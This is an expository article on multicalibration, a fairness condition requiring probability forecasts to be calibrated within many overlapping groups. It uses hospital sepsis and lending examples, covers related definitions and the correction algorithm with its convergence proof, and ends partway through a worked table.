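# Multicalibration: calibrated prediction across many overlapping groups

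## What does calibration promise, and what can it hide?

Multicalibration requires a probability forecast to be right on average at every probability level it uses, both in the population as a whole and within each of many groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a fairness condition in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), to stop learning algorithms from neglecting parts of a population that a coarser check would miss. It builds on calibration, a simpler standard that weather forecasters used long before machine learning researchers did.

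### Predictors, outcomes and the probability nobody sees

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within a day. For each patient it has features X, such as age, sex and laboratory values. A day later it learns the outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not. A predictor is a function p that gives each patient a number p(X) between 0 and 1 as the probability of the outcome. The ideal predictor would give the true conditional probability,

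$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x],$$

which is the probability of sepsis given all the features available to the predictor.

The value of p* depends on which features the hospital records. If it adds a blood test, two patients who used to share a value of p* may have different ones. With no features, p* is the same number for everyone. The data never contain p* itself, only a 0 or a 1 for each patient. We could estimate p* by counting outcomes among identical patients, but *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) points out that no two patients have exactly the same medical history and readings.

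The common way around this is to choose a predictor with a small squared error, the average of (p(X) − Y)². It splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p(X)-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p(X)-p^*(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(p^*(X)-Y)^2].$$

The cross term vanishes because Y − p*(X) averages to zero among people with the same features. The first part is the distance from p to p*, and the second is randomness that no predictor using these features can remove. So lowering the squared error moves p closer to p*, even though nobody observes p*. However, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains that the data reveal only the sum of the two parts. For example, every outcome in one population might be a fair coin flip, while in another population half the people have p* = 1 and the other half have p* = 0. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25 in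 both. That is the best possible result in the first population, but a perfect predictor exists for the second.

Most of the theory below concerns the batch setting, where a learner gets independent samples from one fixed distribution. In the online setting, the learner makes forecasts round by round, and an adversary may choose the outcomes.

### From a correct average to calibration

The weakest sensible check compares two averages. A predictor is accurate in expectation on a group S, up to a permitted error ε, if

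$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(X) - Y \mid X \in S\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

If the predictions fail this check over the whole population, adding the missing amount to every prediction fixes the problem. Roth's lecture notes *Uncertain* show that this also lowers the squared error by the square of that amount.

A correct average is easy to achieve. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which everyone has a true probability p* = 1/2 and a predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is exactly right, but every individual prediction is wrong, and the predictor distinguishes between people whose true probabilities are the same.

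Calibration catches this by looking at level sets. The level set of a value v consists of all individuals who receive v as their prediction. A predictor is calibrated if, for every v it uses,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid p(X) = v\,] = v.$$

In the example just given, the level set of 1 has an average outcome of 1/2, so the predictor fails.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a definition of calibration for forecasters that people still cite: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent should happen in the long run. A calibration curve plots these observed frequencies against the forecasts, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal. Meteorologists already judged forecasts this way. Dawid cites 1977 work by Murphy and Winkler that found experienced weather forecasters to be well calibrated on the whole. The criterion appealed to Dawid partly because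 it needs only the forecasts and the weather records, not a "true" probability of rain for any particular day, a concept Dawid doubted had practical meaning.

Real predictors are never exactly calibrated, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. The best known is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) traces to Foster and Vohra in 1997:

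$$\mathrm{ECE}(p) = \sum_v \Pr[p(X)=v]\cdot\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p(X)=v] - v\,\big|.$$

We weight the gap between the prediction and the average outcome in each level set by the share of people in that level set, then add up the results. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented patients and a predictor whose predictions take three values.

| Predicted value | Patients | Developed sepsis | Average outcome | Gap | Share × gap |
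|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 70 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.040. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.30, so accuracy in expectation holds. The low predictions are too low and the high ones are too high, but the two errors cancel in the average.

Recalibration fixes this in one pass by replacing each predicted value with the average outcome in its level set, so 0.10 becomes 0.14 and 0.80 becomes 0.70. The ECE on these patients drops to zero, and the squared error drops by 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0028. Roth proves that the reduction in squared error always equals this weighted sum of squared gaps. Sampling noise aside, anyone who cares about squared error therefore has no reason to keep a miscalibrated predictor.

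A calibrated predictor mainly lets its user act on the predictions as if they were the true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without it incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is q, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9q without it, so the umbrella is worth taking once q reaches 0.1. Someone who knew p* would follow that rule, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast should do the same, using the forecast in place of q.

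The guarantee also holds approximately when predictions are only approximately calibrated. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an ECE of at most ε, Collina and colleagues show that a person who trusts the predictions loses at most 2ε on average compared with any other rule that turns predictions into actions. This is because treating v as the true frequency in its level set changes the expected payoff of any such rule by at most ε, and comparing two rules can double that error.

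### Two ways to be calibrated and useless

The catch is in the words "any other rule that turns predictions into actions". Those rules use p(X) and nothing else. The same restriction shows up in an equivalent formula for the ECE, which appears in both Gopalan and Hu and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026):

$$\mathrm{ECE}(p) = \max_{h:[0,1]\to\{-1,1\}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,h(p(X))\,(Y - p(X))\,\big].$$

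Here h is a test that assigns a sign to each predicted value. The best test matches the sign of the error in each level set, so errors from different level sets don't cancel. Because h depends only on the prediction and not on the features X, differences between people in the same level set don't affect the result.

In the extreme case, a predictor gives everyone the population average. It has one level set, whose average outcome equals the prediction, so its ECE is zero. Dawid conceded at the outset that a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated. In an example from Collina and colleagues, half of all patients develop sepsis, but the rate is 80 percent among women and 20 percent among men. Telling every patient "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but if sex is the only feature, the forecast is 30 points too low for every woman and 30 points too high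 for every man. The decision guarantee still holds, but it ensures only that a doctor who follows the forecast does as well as the best policy of treating everyone alike, because a rule that can use only a constant must itself be constant. Squared error does show the difference, falling from 0.25 for the constant to 0.16 for the predictor that gives women 0.8 and men 0.2.

Checking calibration separately for women and for men rules out the constant predictor here, but the same failure can recur within a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group S, possibly one that the law protects, made up of two equal halves. Everyone in one half, S′, has p* = 1, and everyone in the other half has p* = 0. A predictor that gives 1/2 to all of S is calibrated on S but wrong about every member. If the outcome is repaying a mortgage, a lender using this predictor gives the same score to people who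 are certain to repay and people who are certain to default, and may well refuse them all.

The two halves must differ in some feature or combination of features, because p* depends only on the available features and would otherwise be 1/2 for everyone in S. The predictor did not use this information. Requiring calibration on S′ as well as S would have corrected the predictions. Every outcome in S′ is 1, so calibration on S′ forces a prediction of 1 for all its members. Every outcome in the other half is 0, so predicting 1 for anyone there would break calibration on S. Any other value given to members of that half has an average outcome of 0, so calibration requires that value to be 0.

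Gopalan and Hu use a two-point version of this population to show that the ECE can rise sharply when predictions improve. Point a always has outcome 0 and point b always has outcome 1. Predicting 1/2 for both gives an ECE of 0. Moving the predictions slightly towards the truth, to 0.49 for a and 0.51 for b, lowers the squared error from 0.25 to about 0.24. But it raises the ECE to 0.49, because a and b are now in separate level sets and each prediction is 0.49 away from its outcome. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into buckets, but in this example the bucketed ECE changes between 0 and nearly 1/2 depending on whether the number of narrow buckets is odd or even. This is partly a technical defect of the ECE, which smoother measures avoid. The more basic problem is that calibration tests a predictor only on its own level sets, so a predictor that draws fewer distinctions is tested on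 fewer groups.

### Why not recalibrate each group?

The obvious response is to let someone other than the predictor choose the groups. According to *HappyMap* (2023), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan were the first to propose calibration on each of several disjoint groups as a fairness condition, and it became one of the competing conditions in the fairness disputes of 2016 and 2017. Calibrating a predictor on disjoint groups is as easy as calibrating it on the whole population, because each group can be treated as its own population and each predicted value replaced with the average outcome among the group members who received it.

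This fails when groups overlap. Suppose the hospital cares about women and about patients over 65, and that sepsis develops in 40 percent of younger women, 80 percent of older women and 60 percent of older men, with equal numbers in each category. The predictor starts by giving everyone 0.5. Recalibrating on women moves all of them to 0.6, which is correct for women as a group. Recalibrating on older patients then moves the older women from 0.6 to 0.8 and the older men from 0.5 to 0.6, which are both correct. But the only women still at 0.6 are the younger ones, whose rate is 40 percent, so the second correction has undone the first. Another pass would fix this small case, but with thousands of overlapping groups it is far from obvious that the passes ever end.

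Dividing the population into a cell for every combination of features and recalibrating each one would avoid overlap, but it would take far more patients than the hospital has. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 cells. Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expectation) requires about 740 observed outcomes to estimate the rate in one cell to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. That is more than 770 million patients in total, even if they were spread evenly across the cells.

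Requiring calibration on every subset of the population is impractical. A subset can consist of people who share one exact set of features, and calibration on that subset means predicting p* for them. Roth notes that if every subset is included and no error is allowed, p* is the only predictor that qualifies. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that no learner can find p* from a small sample. Requiring calibration on only a few large groups defined by race or sex, however, leaves S′ unprotected.

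The groups also can't be chosen in hindsight. An auditor who waits for the outcomes can always collect people who did better than their predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the learner may have done too little to identify these people's potential, or they may just have been lucky. Dawid had faced a version of this problem with weather forecasts. His theorem covers almost any selection of days on which to compare forecasts with rain, provided that the decision to include a day uses only what was known the day before. Without that condition, one could select the dry days and make any forecaster look inaccurate.

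A well-chosen selection that meets this condition can reveal errors that overall calibration hides. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats days as independent and, after r rainy days out of n, forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). If rain in fact follows 70 percent of rainy days and 30 percent of dry ones, then in the long run half the days are rainy, the forecasts settle at 50 percent, and the forecaster is well calibrated. But on days that follow a rainy day, the forecasts are 20 points too low. Anyone could have picked out those days before their outcomes arrived, using only the past record. The same was true of S′ for anyone who knew which features to combine. This raises the question of which groups, among all those that could be picked out in advance, a predictor should have to get right.

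## What exactly does multicalibration require?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a predictor should be calibrated on every group that can be identified from the features with limited computing power. Their reason is that the learner could have found these groups by running the same computations. They consider it unreasonable to expect the learner to find a group that no feasible computation on the available data could identify.

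### Groups that a limited computation can find

A group is represented by a function c that takes a person's features and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The class of groups C consists of all such functions below some limit of complexity. One example in the 2017 paper is the class of conjunctions of four attributes, such as "female, over 65, diabetic and not a smoker". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 4,845 ways to choose four and 16 possible sets of answers for each choice, which makes 77,520 groups. Every person belongs to 4,845 of them. Small decision trees, in which each yes-or-no question depends on the previous answers, can describe more groups. At the extreme, C contains every group that can be recognized by a circuit of polynomial size, which is a network of logic gates whose number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. That covers essentially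 every group that a practical program could pick out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call such groups computationally identifiable.

The functions in C don't have to mention race, sex or any other protected attribute. In the mortgage example, the people in S who were certain to repay are protected if some function in C describes them, whether or not they are a legally protected group. A random subset of the population gets no such protection, because in general it can only be described by listing its members.

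Limiting the complexity also makes the requirement achievable with a realistic sample. If the 20 features were independent and each split the patients evenly, every four-attribute group would contain a sixteenth of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 outcomes per group would be enough to simultaneously estimate the averages of all 77,520 groups to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. That takes roughly 48,000 patients, compared with 770 million for a separate estimate in every cell. It also eases the worry about hindsight, since it is unlikely that any of the 77,520 groups did much better than its true probabilities by luck. Estimating the average at each predicted value takes more data, but the required sample still grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

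*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes this approach as a bridge between group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness requires that demographic groups, usually disjoint, receive similar treatment on average, which is too coarse to protect the creditworthy half of S. Individual fairness would protect them by requiring similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose at hand, but it needs a measure of similarity. The natural measure is the difference between two people's true probabilities, which can't be learned from a small sample. The choice of C determines where multicalibration lies between the two kinds of fairness. It requires only ordinary calibration if C contains just the whole population, and p* itself if C contains every subset.

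When C is small, multicalibrated predictions can be coarse. If C has k groups, sorting people by exactly which groups they belong to gives at most 2^k cells. Predicting the average outcome in each cell is perfectly multicalibrated because every group is a union of cells, yet any two people who belong to the same groups get the same number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this construction to show that a fixed number of groups does not change how fast the required sample grows as the permitted error shrinks. The available features also limit how finely a predictor can distinguish people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that if the lender knows only whether someone belongs to S, multicalibration does not meaningfully protect the qualified members of S.

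Some researchers doubt that combinations of feature values are the right way to define groups. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, cite the criticism that demographic features only approximate the shared experience that makes a group matter. They take the relevant groups to be clusters that emerge in the population. In their model, each person comes from one of several unknown distributions. Nobody can be sure which, so one of their measures counts a person's error towards each cluster in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to it. Finding the clusters first and then calibrating on each works only if the clusters are well separated. Dai and colleagues instead calibrate on every plausible clustering at once, which needs no separation. The probability of belonging to a cluster is a function of the features,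 so this is still multicalibration, with functions c that take values between 0 and 1. The disagreement is about who should choose C and on what grounds, which the definition does not specify.

### Measuring the error

No real predictor is exactly calibrated on thousands of groups, so a usable definition has to permit some error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call p α-calibrated on a group S if we can set aside at most a fraction α of S so that the remaining members, T, satisfy

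$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(X) \mid X \in T,\ p(X)=v\,] - v\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every predicted value } v.$$

The predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every set S in C. Replacing Y with p*(X) gives an equivalent definition, because their averages are the same.

The definition lets us set aside a fraction α of each group because some predictions are rare. If only three members of S receive the value 0.62, no realistic sample will show whether 0.62 is right for them. A predictor that gave everyone a different number would have this problem everywhere, so the 2017 algorithm rounds predictions to a grid. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, treats all predictions in an interval as one, and ignores any interval that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. There are 1/λ intervals, so the ignored ones hold at most a fraction α of the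 group, as the definition allows. With α = λ = 0.1, there are ten intervals, and the algorithm ignores those with less than 1 percent of the group. The algorithm then replaces each prediction with the average prediction in its interval. This moves each prediction by at most λ, so the final predictor is (α + λ)-multicalibrated, or 0.2-multicalibrated in this example. A finer grid allows more distinctions between people but requires more data and computing time.

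The tolerance applies to the average error in each level set, so the total error it permits grows with the number of people in the set. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this so that a predictor couldn't hide large errors by splitting the population into many small level sets. Suppose instead that each level set's total error were divided by the size of the whole population, and the tolerance were 0.01. A predictor could give a different value to each of 1,000 equal slices of the population, be wrong by 0.5 about everyone, and still pass, because each slice would contribute only 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005.

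Recent work usually replaces these conditions with a single number, the multicalibration error:

$$\mathrm{MC}(p; C) = \max_{c \in C} \sum_v \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(X)=v\}\,(v - Y)\,]\,\big|.$$

Here **1**{p(X) = v} is 1 for people who receive the value v and 0 for everyone else. For one group c, the sum is the ECE counting only members of c, and the maximum is the error for the worst group. Adding the errors over all values stops the trick with the slices from working, since 1,000 errors of 0.0005 add up to 0.5. Rare values no longer need special treatment because they add little to the sum. The formula also covers randomized predictors, which draw their value at random each time, if we replace the indicator with the probability of drawing v for a person with features X.

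Because the expectation is taken over the whole population, the sum for a group equals the group's share of the population times the ECE within it. A multicalibration error of 0.01 therefore guarantees an ECE of at most 0.1 within a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, but guarantees nothing for a group that makes up 1 percent. Small groups are hard to protect under any definition, since a sample of 10,000 patients contains only about 100 from the smaller group. The 2017 paper therefore gives guarantees only for groups above a minimum share of the population.

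Within a single group, the two definitions agree up to a square root. If p is α-calibrated on S in the 2017 sense, the ECE within S is at most 2α, because the members we keep and those we set aside each contribute at most α. Conversely, suppose the ECE within S is ε. The level sets with a gap above √ε hold at most a fraction √ε of the group, so setting them aside shows that p is √ε-calibrated on S. For example, an ECE of 0.01 guarantees that p is 0.1-calibrated.

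### Weaker and stronger versions

Calibration within every group is expensive to achieve, so it is natural to ask whether two cheaper conditions would do the same job together. One is ordinary calibration on the whole population. The other is multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction be right in each group:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,(Y - p(X))\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

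A predictor that meets both conditions has calibrated multiaccuracy. A population of two equal groups, A and B, shows what calibrated multiaccuracy can miss. Half of each group receives the prediction 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The table gives the average outcomes.

| | Outcome among those who receive 0.3 | Outcome among those who receive 0.7 | Average prediction | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
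| Group A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the whole population and perfectly multiaccurate, yet it is off by 0.1 at every level in both groups. In A the low prediction is too low and the high one is too high, and in B the reverse is true. Each combination of group and prediction covers a quarter of the population, so each group has an error of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is also the multicalibration error. If a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 0.35, it will turn away half of A, even though those patients' true risk is 0.4.

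Multiaccuracy is popular because ordinary training can produce it. Suppose p is the weighted sum of functions in C that has the smallest squared error. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to each weight is zero. For the weight on c, that derivative is −2E[c(X)(Y − p(X))], so the average error on c is zero too. Recalibrating p as well takes little extra work. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) found that multiaccuracy and calibration are each weak alone, but calibrated multiaccuracy has several consequences for learning theory and complexity theory that researchers had previously derived only from multicalibration.

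Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill in the space between multiaccuracy and multicalibration with a more general condition:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,w(p(X))\,(Y - p(X))\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and } w \in W.$$

The weight functions w depend only on the prediction. If W contains only the constant 1, the requirement is multiaccuracy. If each w picks out one narrow interval of predictions, the requirement is multicalibration on a grid. Degree-k multicalibration uses the powers 1, p, p², …, p^(k−1) as weights, so the degree-2 version adds one condition to multiaccuracy, with w equal to the prediction itself. The predictor in the table already fails this condition for A, where the result is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01 instead of zero.

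The degree-2 condition prevents overconfidence within groups. Write E_c for the average over group c. If the condition holds exactly, then E_c[p·p*] = E_c[p²], and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_c[(p^* - p)^2] = \mathbb{E}_c[(p^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}_c[p^2].$$

The left side can't be negative, so the average squared prediction can't exceed the average squared true probability. Multiaccuracy makes the two averages equal, so the predictions can't vary more within the group than the true probabilities do. If everyone in a group has the same p*, everyone must get the same prediction. This is surprising, because you can't tell from 0/1 outcomes alone how much the true probabilities vary, as the population of fair coin flips showed. In the table, if everyone in the same cell has the same p*, the average squared prediction in A is 0.29 and the average squared true probability is only 0.26, so the predictions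 exaggerate the differences between members of A. The sample needed for the degree-2 version also grows only polynomially with the number of possible outcome classes, whereas the known methods for full multicalibration need samples that grow exponentially.

Errors can still cancel at degree 2. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to one third of the population each, and the average outcomes in those thirds are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.85. The errors are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.05, which sum to zero both before and after we multiply each by its prediction. With the whole population as the only group, this predictor therefore satisfies the degree-2 condition without being calibrated. The predictor in the table has calibrated multiaccuracy but fails the degree-2 condition, so neither condition implies the other. Raising the degree brings the requirement closer to smooth multicalibration, which allows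 every weight function that changes no faster than the prediction does and avoids the sudden jumps of the ECE.

Swap multicalibration is stronger than multicalibration. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define it by letting an auditor choose a different group for each predicted value. In the formula, the maximum moves inside the sum:

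$$\sum_v \Pr[p(X)=v]\cdot \max_{c \in C}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,(Y - v) \mid p(X) = v\,]\,\big|.$$

Letting the auditor choose a different group at each predicted value can greatly increase the measured error. Suppose a predictor uses ten values equally often, and patients have ten independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the patients at every value. Among patients who receive the first value, the average outcome is 0.2 above the prediction for those with the first feature and 0.2 below it for those without. The same is true of the second feature at the second value, and so on. The group with any given feature has errors at only one of the ten values, so its error is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. An auditor who can switch groups finds an error of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 at every value, so the swap error is 0.1.

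The gap can't exceed this factor of ten, because no single predicted value can contribute more to the swap error than the ordinary multicalibration error. With m values, the swap error is at most m times as large. Rounding the predictions to about 1/√ε values therefore turns a multicalibration error of ε into a swap error of at most about 2√ε. Gopalan and colleagues add that the known algorithms for multicalibration already achieve the swap version, because they search each level set separately for a group with errors. For these reasons, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, treat multicalibration and its swap version as essentially the same, up to polynomial changes in the error. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) similarly shows that rounding any multicalibrated predictor achieves strict multicalibration, a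 closely related notion, but with a much larger error.

The next table applies each condition to the predictor for A and B, with A, B and the whole population as the groups in C.

| Condition | What has to be small | Error for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Average error in each group | 0 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Average error in each group, and the ECE of the whole population | 0 |
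| Degree-2 multicalibration | Average error in each group, both unweighted and weighted by the prediction | 0.01 |
| Multicalibration | Errors at all predicted values, added up within one group | 0.05 |
| Swap multicalibration | Errors at all predicted values, each in its worst group, added up | 0.05 |

Swap multicalibration implies multicalibration. Multicalibration implies both calibrated multiaccuracy and every low-degree version of multicalibration, and each of these implies multiaccuracy. These implications assume only that C includes the whole population, since otherwise the predictor need not be calibrated overall.

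### Variances, quantiles and other statistics

A probability is the mean of a 0/1 outcome. If the outcome is the number of days a patient spends in hospital, the hospital may also want to forecast other statistics, such as the variance or the length that 90 percent of stays don't exceed. A predictor of a statistic is multicalibrated if, among the members of any group who receive a given predicted value, the statistic of their outcomes equals that value. For some statistics, no predictor can satisfy this definition.

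Variance is one of them. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of people. The outcome is always 1 for the first type and always 2 for the second. The variance within each type is zero, so calibration on each type requires predicting zero for everyone. The whole population then forms one level set, but its variance is 1/4 because half the outcomes are 1 and half are 2. If C contains both types and the whole population, no predictor of the variance can be calibrated on all three. Even predicting the true variance of each person's outcome fails, because pooling people with different means increases the variance without making anyone's own outcome less certain.

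Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, worked out which statistics have this problem. They call a statistic sensible for calibration if the predictor that gives its true value for each person is always calibrated. Their theorem is that, under mild conditions, these are exactly the elicitable statistics. A statistic is elicitable if some loss function has its smallest expected value precisely at the statistic. The mean is elicitable because it minimizes the expected squared error. A quantile is elicitable too. The τ-quantile, the value that a fraction τ of outcomes don't exceed, minimizes the expected value of

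$$(1-\tau)\,\gamma + \max(y - \gamma,\, 0),$$

where γ is the forecast and y the outcome. The mild conditions are mainly that the statistic changes continuously with the distribution of outcomes, and that small changes in the distribution can always move it both up and down.

Suppose two types of people have different distributions of outcomes but the same value γ of an elicitable statistic. If we pool them, the expected loss of any forecast is a weighted average of its expected losses for the two types. Both losses are smallest at γ, so their average is too, and the pooled statistic is still γ. The same holds for any number of types, so the true predictor is calibrated on every group. To prove the converse, Noarov and Roth use a 2014 theorem by Steinwart and colleagues. It implies that for any statistic that is not elicitable, there are two distributions with the same value of the statistic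 and a mixture of them with a different value. If two types of people have these distributions and are combined in the same proportions as the mixture, the true predictor is miscalibrated on the combined population, as with the variance.

The theorem rules out many of the statistics that financial firms use to measure risk. Noarov and Roth show that in one large family, the distortion risk measures, only means, quantiles and two close variants of quantiles are sensible for calibration. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the outcomes above a chosen quantile, belongs to this family but is not sensible for calibration. International banking rules have adopted CVaR instead of quantiles to set how much capital banks must hold against market risk.

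A predictor can avoid this problem by forecasting a second statistic along with the first. In the example with outcomes 1 and 2, a predictor that reports both the mean and the variance gives one type (1, 0) and the other (2, 0). The two types no longer share a level set, and both forecasts are right. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach. It requires the true mean and variance to match the forecasts among the members of any group who receive the same pair of forecasts. The approach also works for higher moments, which are averages of higher powers of the distance from the mean.

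With such a pair, the hospital can also state a range for each patient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an outcome falls t or more from its mean is at most the variance divided by t². Among patients whose forecast is a mean of 5 days and a variance of 1, at most 1/4.5², or about 5 percent, will have stays 4.5 days or more away from 5. So about 95 percent or more will stay between 0.5 and 9.5 days, and this holds within every group in C. Chebyshev's inequality covers every possible distribution, so the range is often wider than it needs to be. Multicalibrated quantiles avoid this. If a hospital forecasts the 5 percent and 95 percent quantiles, about 90 percent of stays in each group will fall between them. Quantiles are elicitable, so each can be calibrated without forecasting a second quantity alongside it.

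Noarov and Roth extend the remedy to other pairs in which the second statistic becomes elicitable once we know the first. In their main examples, the first statistic minimizes an expected loss, and the second is the minimum value of that expected loss. The mean and the variance form such a pair, because the mean minimizes expected squared error and the variance is the minimum. A quantile and its CVaR form another, so a predictor can be multicalibrated for CVaR after all if it also forecasts the quantile.

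Lu and colleagues (2026) extend this from pairs to longer sequences and don't require the statistics to come from a single loss function. Their example is hospital planning. Two sets of patients may have the same expected stay and the same variance, while in one of them most patients leave close to the expected day and a few stay far longer. The skewness, which measures this asymmetry, tells them apart. A forecast m of the mean, σ² of the variance and s of the skewness has three errors to check:

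$$Y - m, \qquad (Y - m)^2 - \sigma^2, \qquad \left(\frac{Y-m}{\sigma}\right)^3 - s.$$

The errors in the mean, variance and skewness must each average to zero among the members of any group who receive the same three forecasts. The order matters because the error in the variance is meaningful only if the mean is right, and the error in the skewness is meaningful only if both are right. Each further statistic divides people into smaller level sets. Lu and colleagues prove that for k statistics, with k at least 2, the required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε^(k+2).

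## How is a predictor made multicalibrated, and why does the procedure stop?

In the hospital example, recalibrating on older patients undid a correction just made for women. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an algorithm that does little more than repeat such corrections eventually stops, even with thousands of overlapping groups. A few lines of algebra are enough to show this.

### The correction algorithm

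The algorithm needs the class of groups C and three numbers: the tolerance α, the width λ of the intervals into which it sorts predictions, and the smallest share γ of the population that any group in C may have.

1. Give everyone the prediction 1/2.
2. Take a group S in C and an interval of predictions, and find the members of S whose current predictions lie in that interval. Skip them if they make up less than a fraction αλ of S.
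3. Compare their average outcome with their average prediction. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to each of their predictions. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every group and interval, pass after pass, until a whole pass makes no correction.
5. Replace each prediction with the average prediction in its interval.

When a pass makes no correction, the average prediction is within α of the truth on every intersection large enough to check. After step 5, the predictor is therefore (α + λ)-multicalibrated.

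A simpler version of the procedure shifts the predictions for whole groups, without sorting their members by predicted value, and produces a multiaccurate predictor. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already found it in 2009 while working on a problem in complexity theory.

### Why the corrections must end

The proof tracks the average squared distance between the predictor and the true conditional probability, E[(p*(X) − p(X))²]. Suppose the algorithm corrects an intersection T that contains a share m of the population, and let δ be the average of p* − p over T. The correction adds δ to every prediction in T and leaves all others alone, so the squared distance falls by

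$$m\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2-(p^*-p-\delta)^2 \,\big|\, T\big] = m\,(2\delta\cdot\delta-\delta^2) = m\delta^2.$$

Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 can only help, because p* always lies between those limits.

The algorithm corrects only gaps of at least α, and only on intersections that hold at least a fraction αλ of a group. Since the group holds at least a share γ of the population, m is at least αλγ. Each correction therefore lowers the squared distance by at least α² × αλγ = α³λγ. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, so there can be at most 1/(α³λγ) corrections. With α, λ and γ all equal to 0.1, the limit is 100,000. Starting from 1/2 lowers the limit to 25,000, because no true probability is more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so the squared distance starts at no more than 1/4.

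Individual predictions can move back and forth, but the predictor as a whole can never return to an earlier state, because each correction brings it closer to p*. Calculating its distance from p* requires knowing p*, but each correction lowers the squared error on actual outcomes by the same amount as it lowers that distance.

This calculation uses the exact average in each intersection, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate that average from data. If the estimated gap is off by η, the squared distance falls by m(δ² − η²) instead of mδ², so a correction helps whenever the error is smaller than the true gap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow an error of up to α/4 and correct only gaps of at least α/2. Each correction still makes at least 3/16 of the progress in the exact calculation, so the number of corrections remains at most a constant times 1/(α³λγ).

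For the simpler version that shifts whole groups, the bound is O(1/(α²γ)). Multicalibration adds a factor of 1/(αλ) because the procedure has to correct small slices of a group one at a time.

The number of groups does not appear in either bound, so adding groups to C doesn't raise the limit on corrections. It does make each pass longer, because the algorithm has more intersections to check. Checking the groups one by one is slow when C is very large, and finding a violated group faster is itself a learning problem.

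### Two overlapping groups, followed to the end

Suppose two groups A and B divide the population into four equal cells. The average outcome is 0.2 among people in neither group, 0.4 among those only in A, 0.6 among those only in B, and 0.8 among those in both. The class C contains A, B and the whole population. The algorithm may check intersections in any order, and here it takes A first, then B, then the whole population. The last column gives the squared distance from the predictions to the cell averages.

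| Correction | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0500 |
| 1. A at 0.5: add 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0450 |
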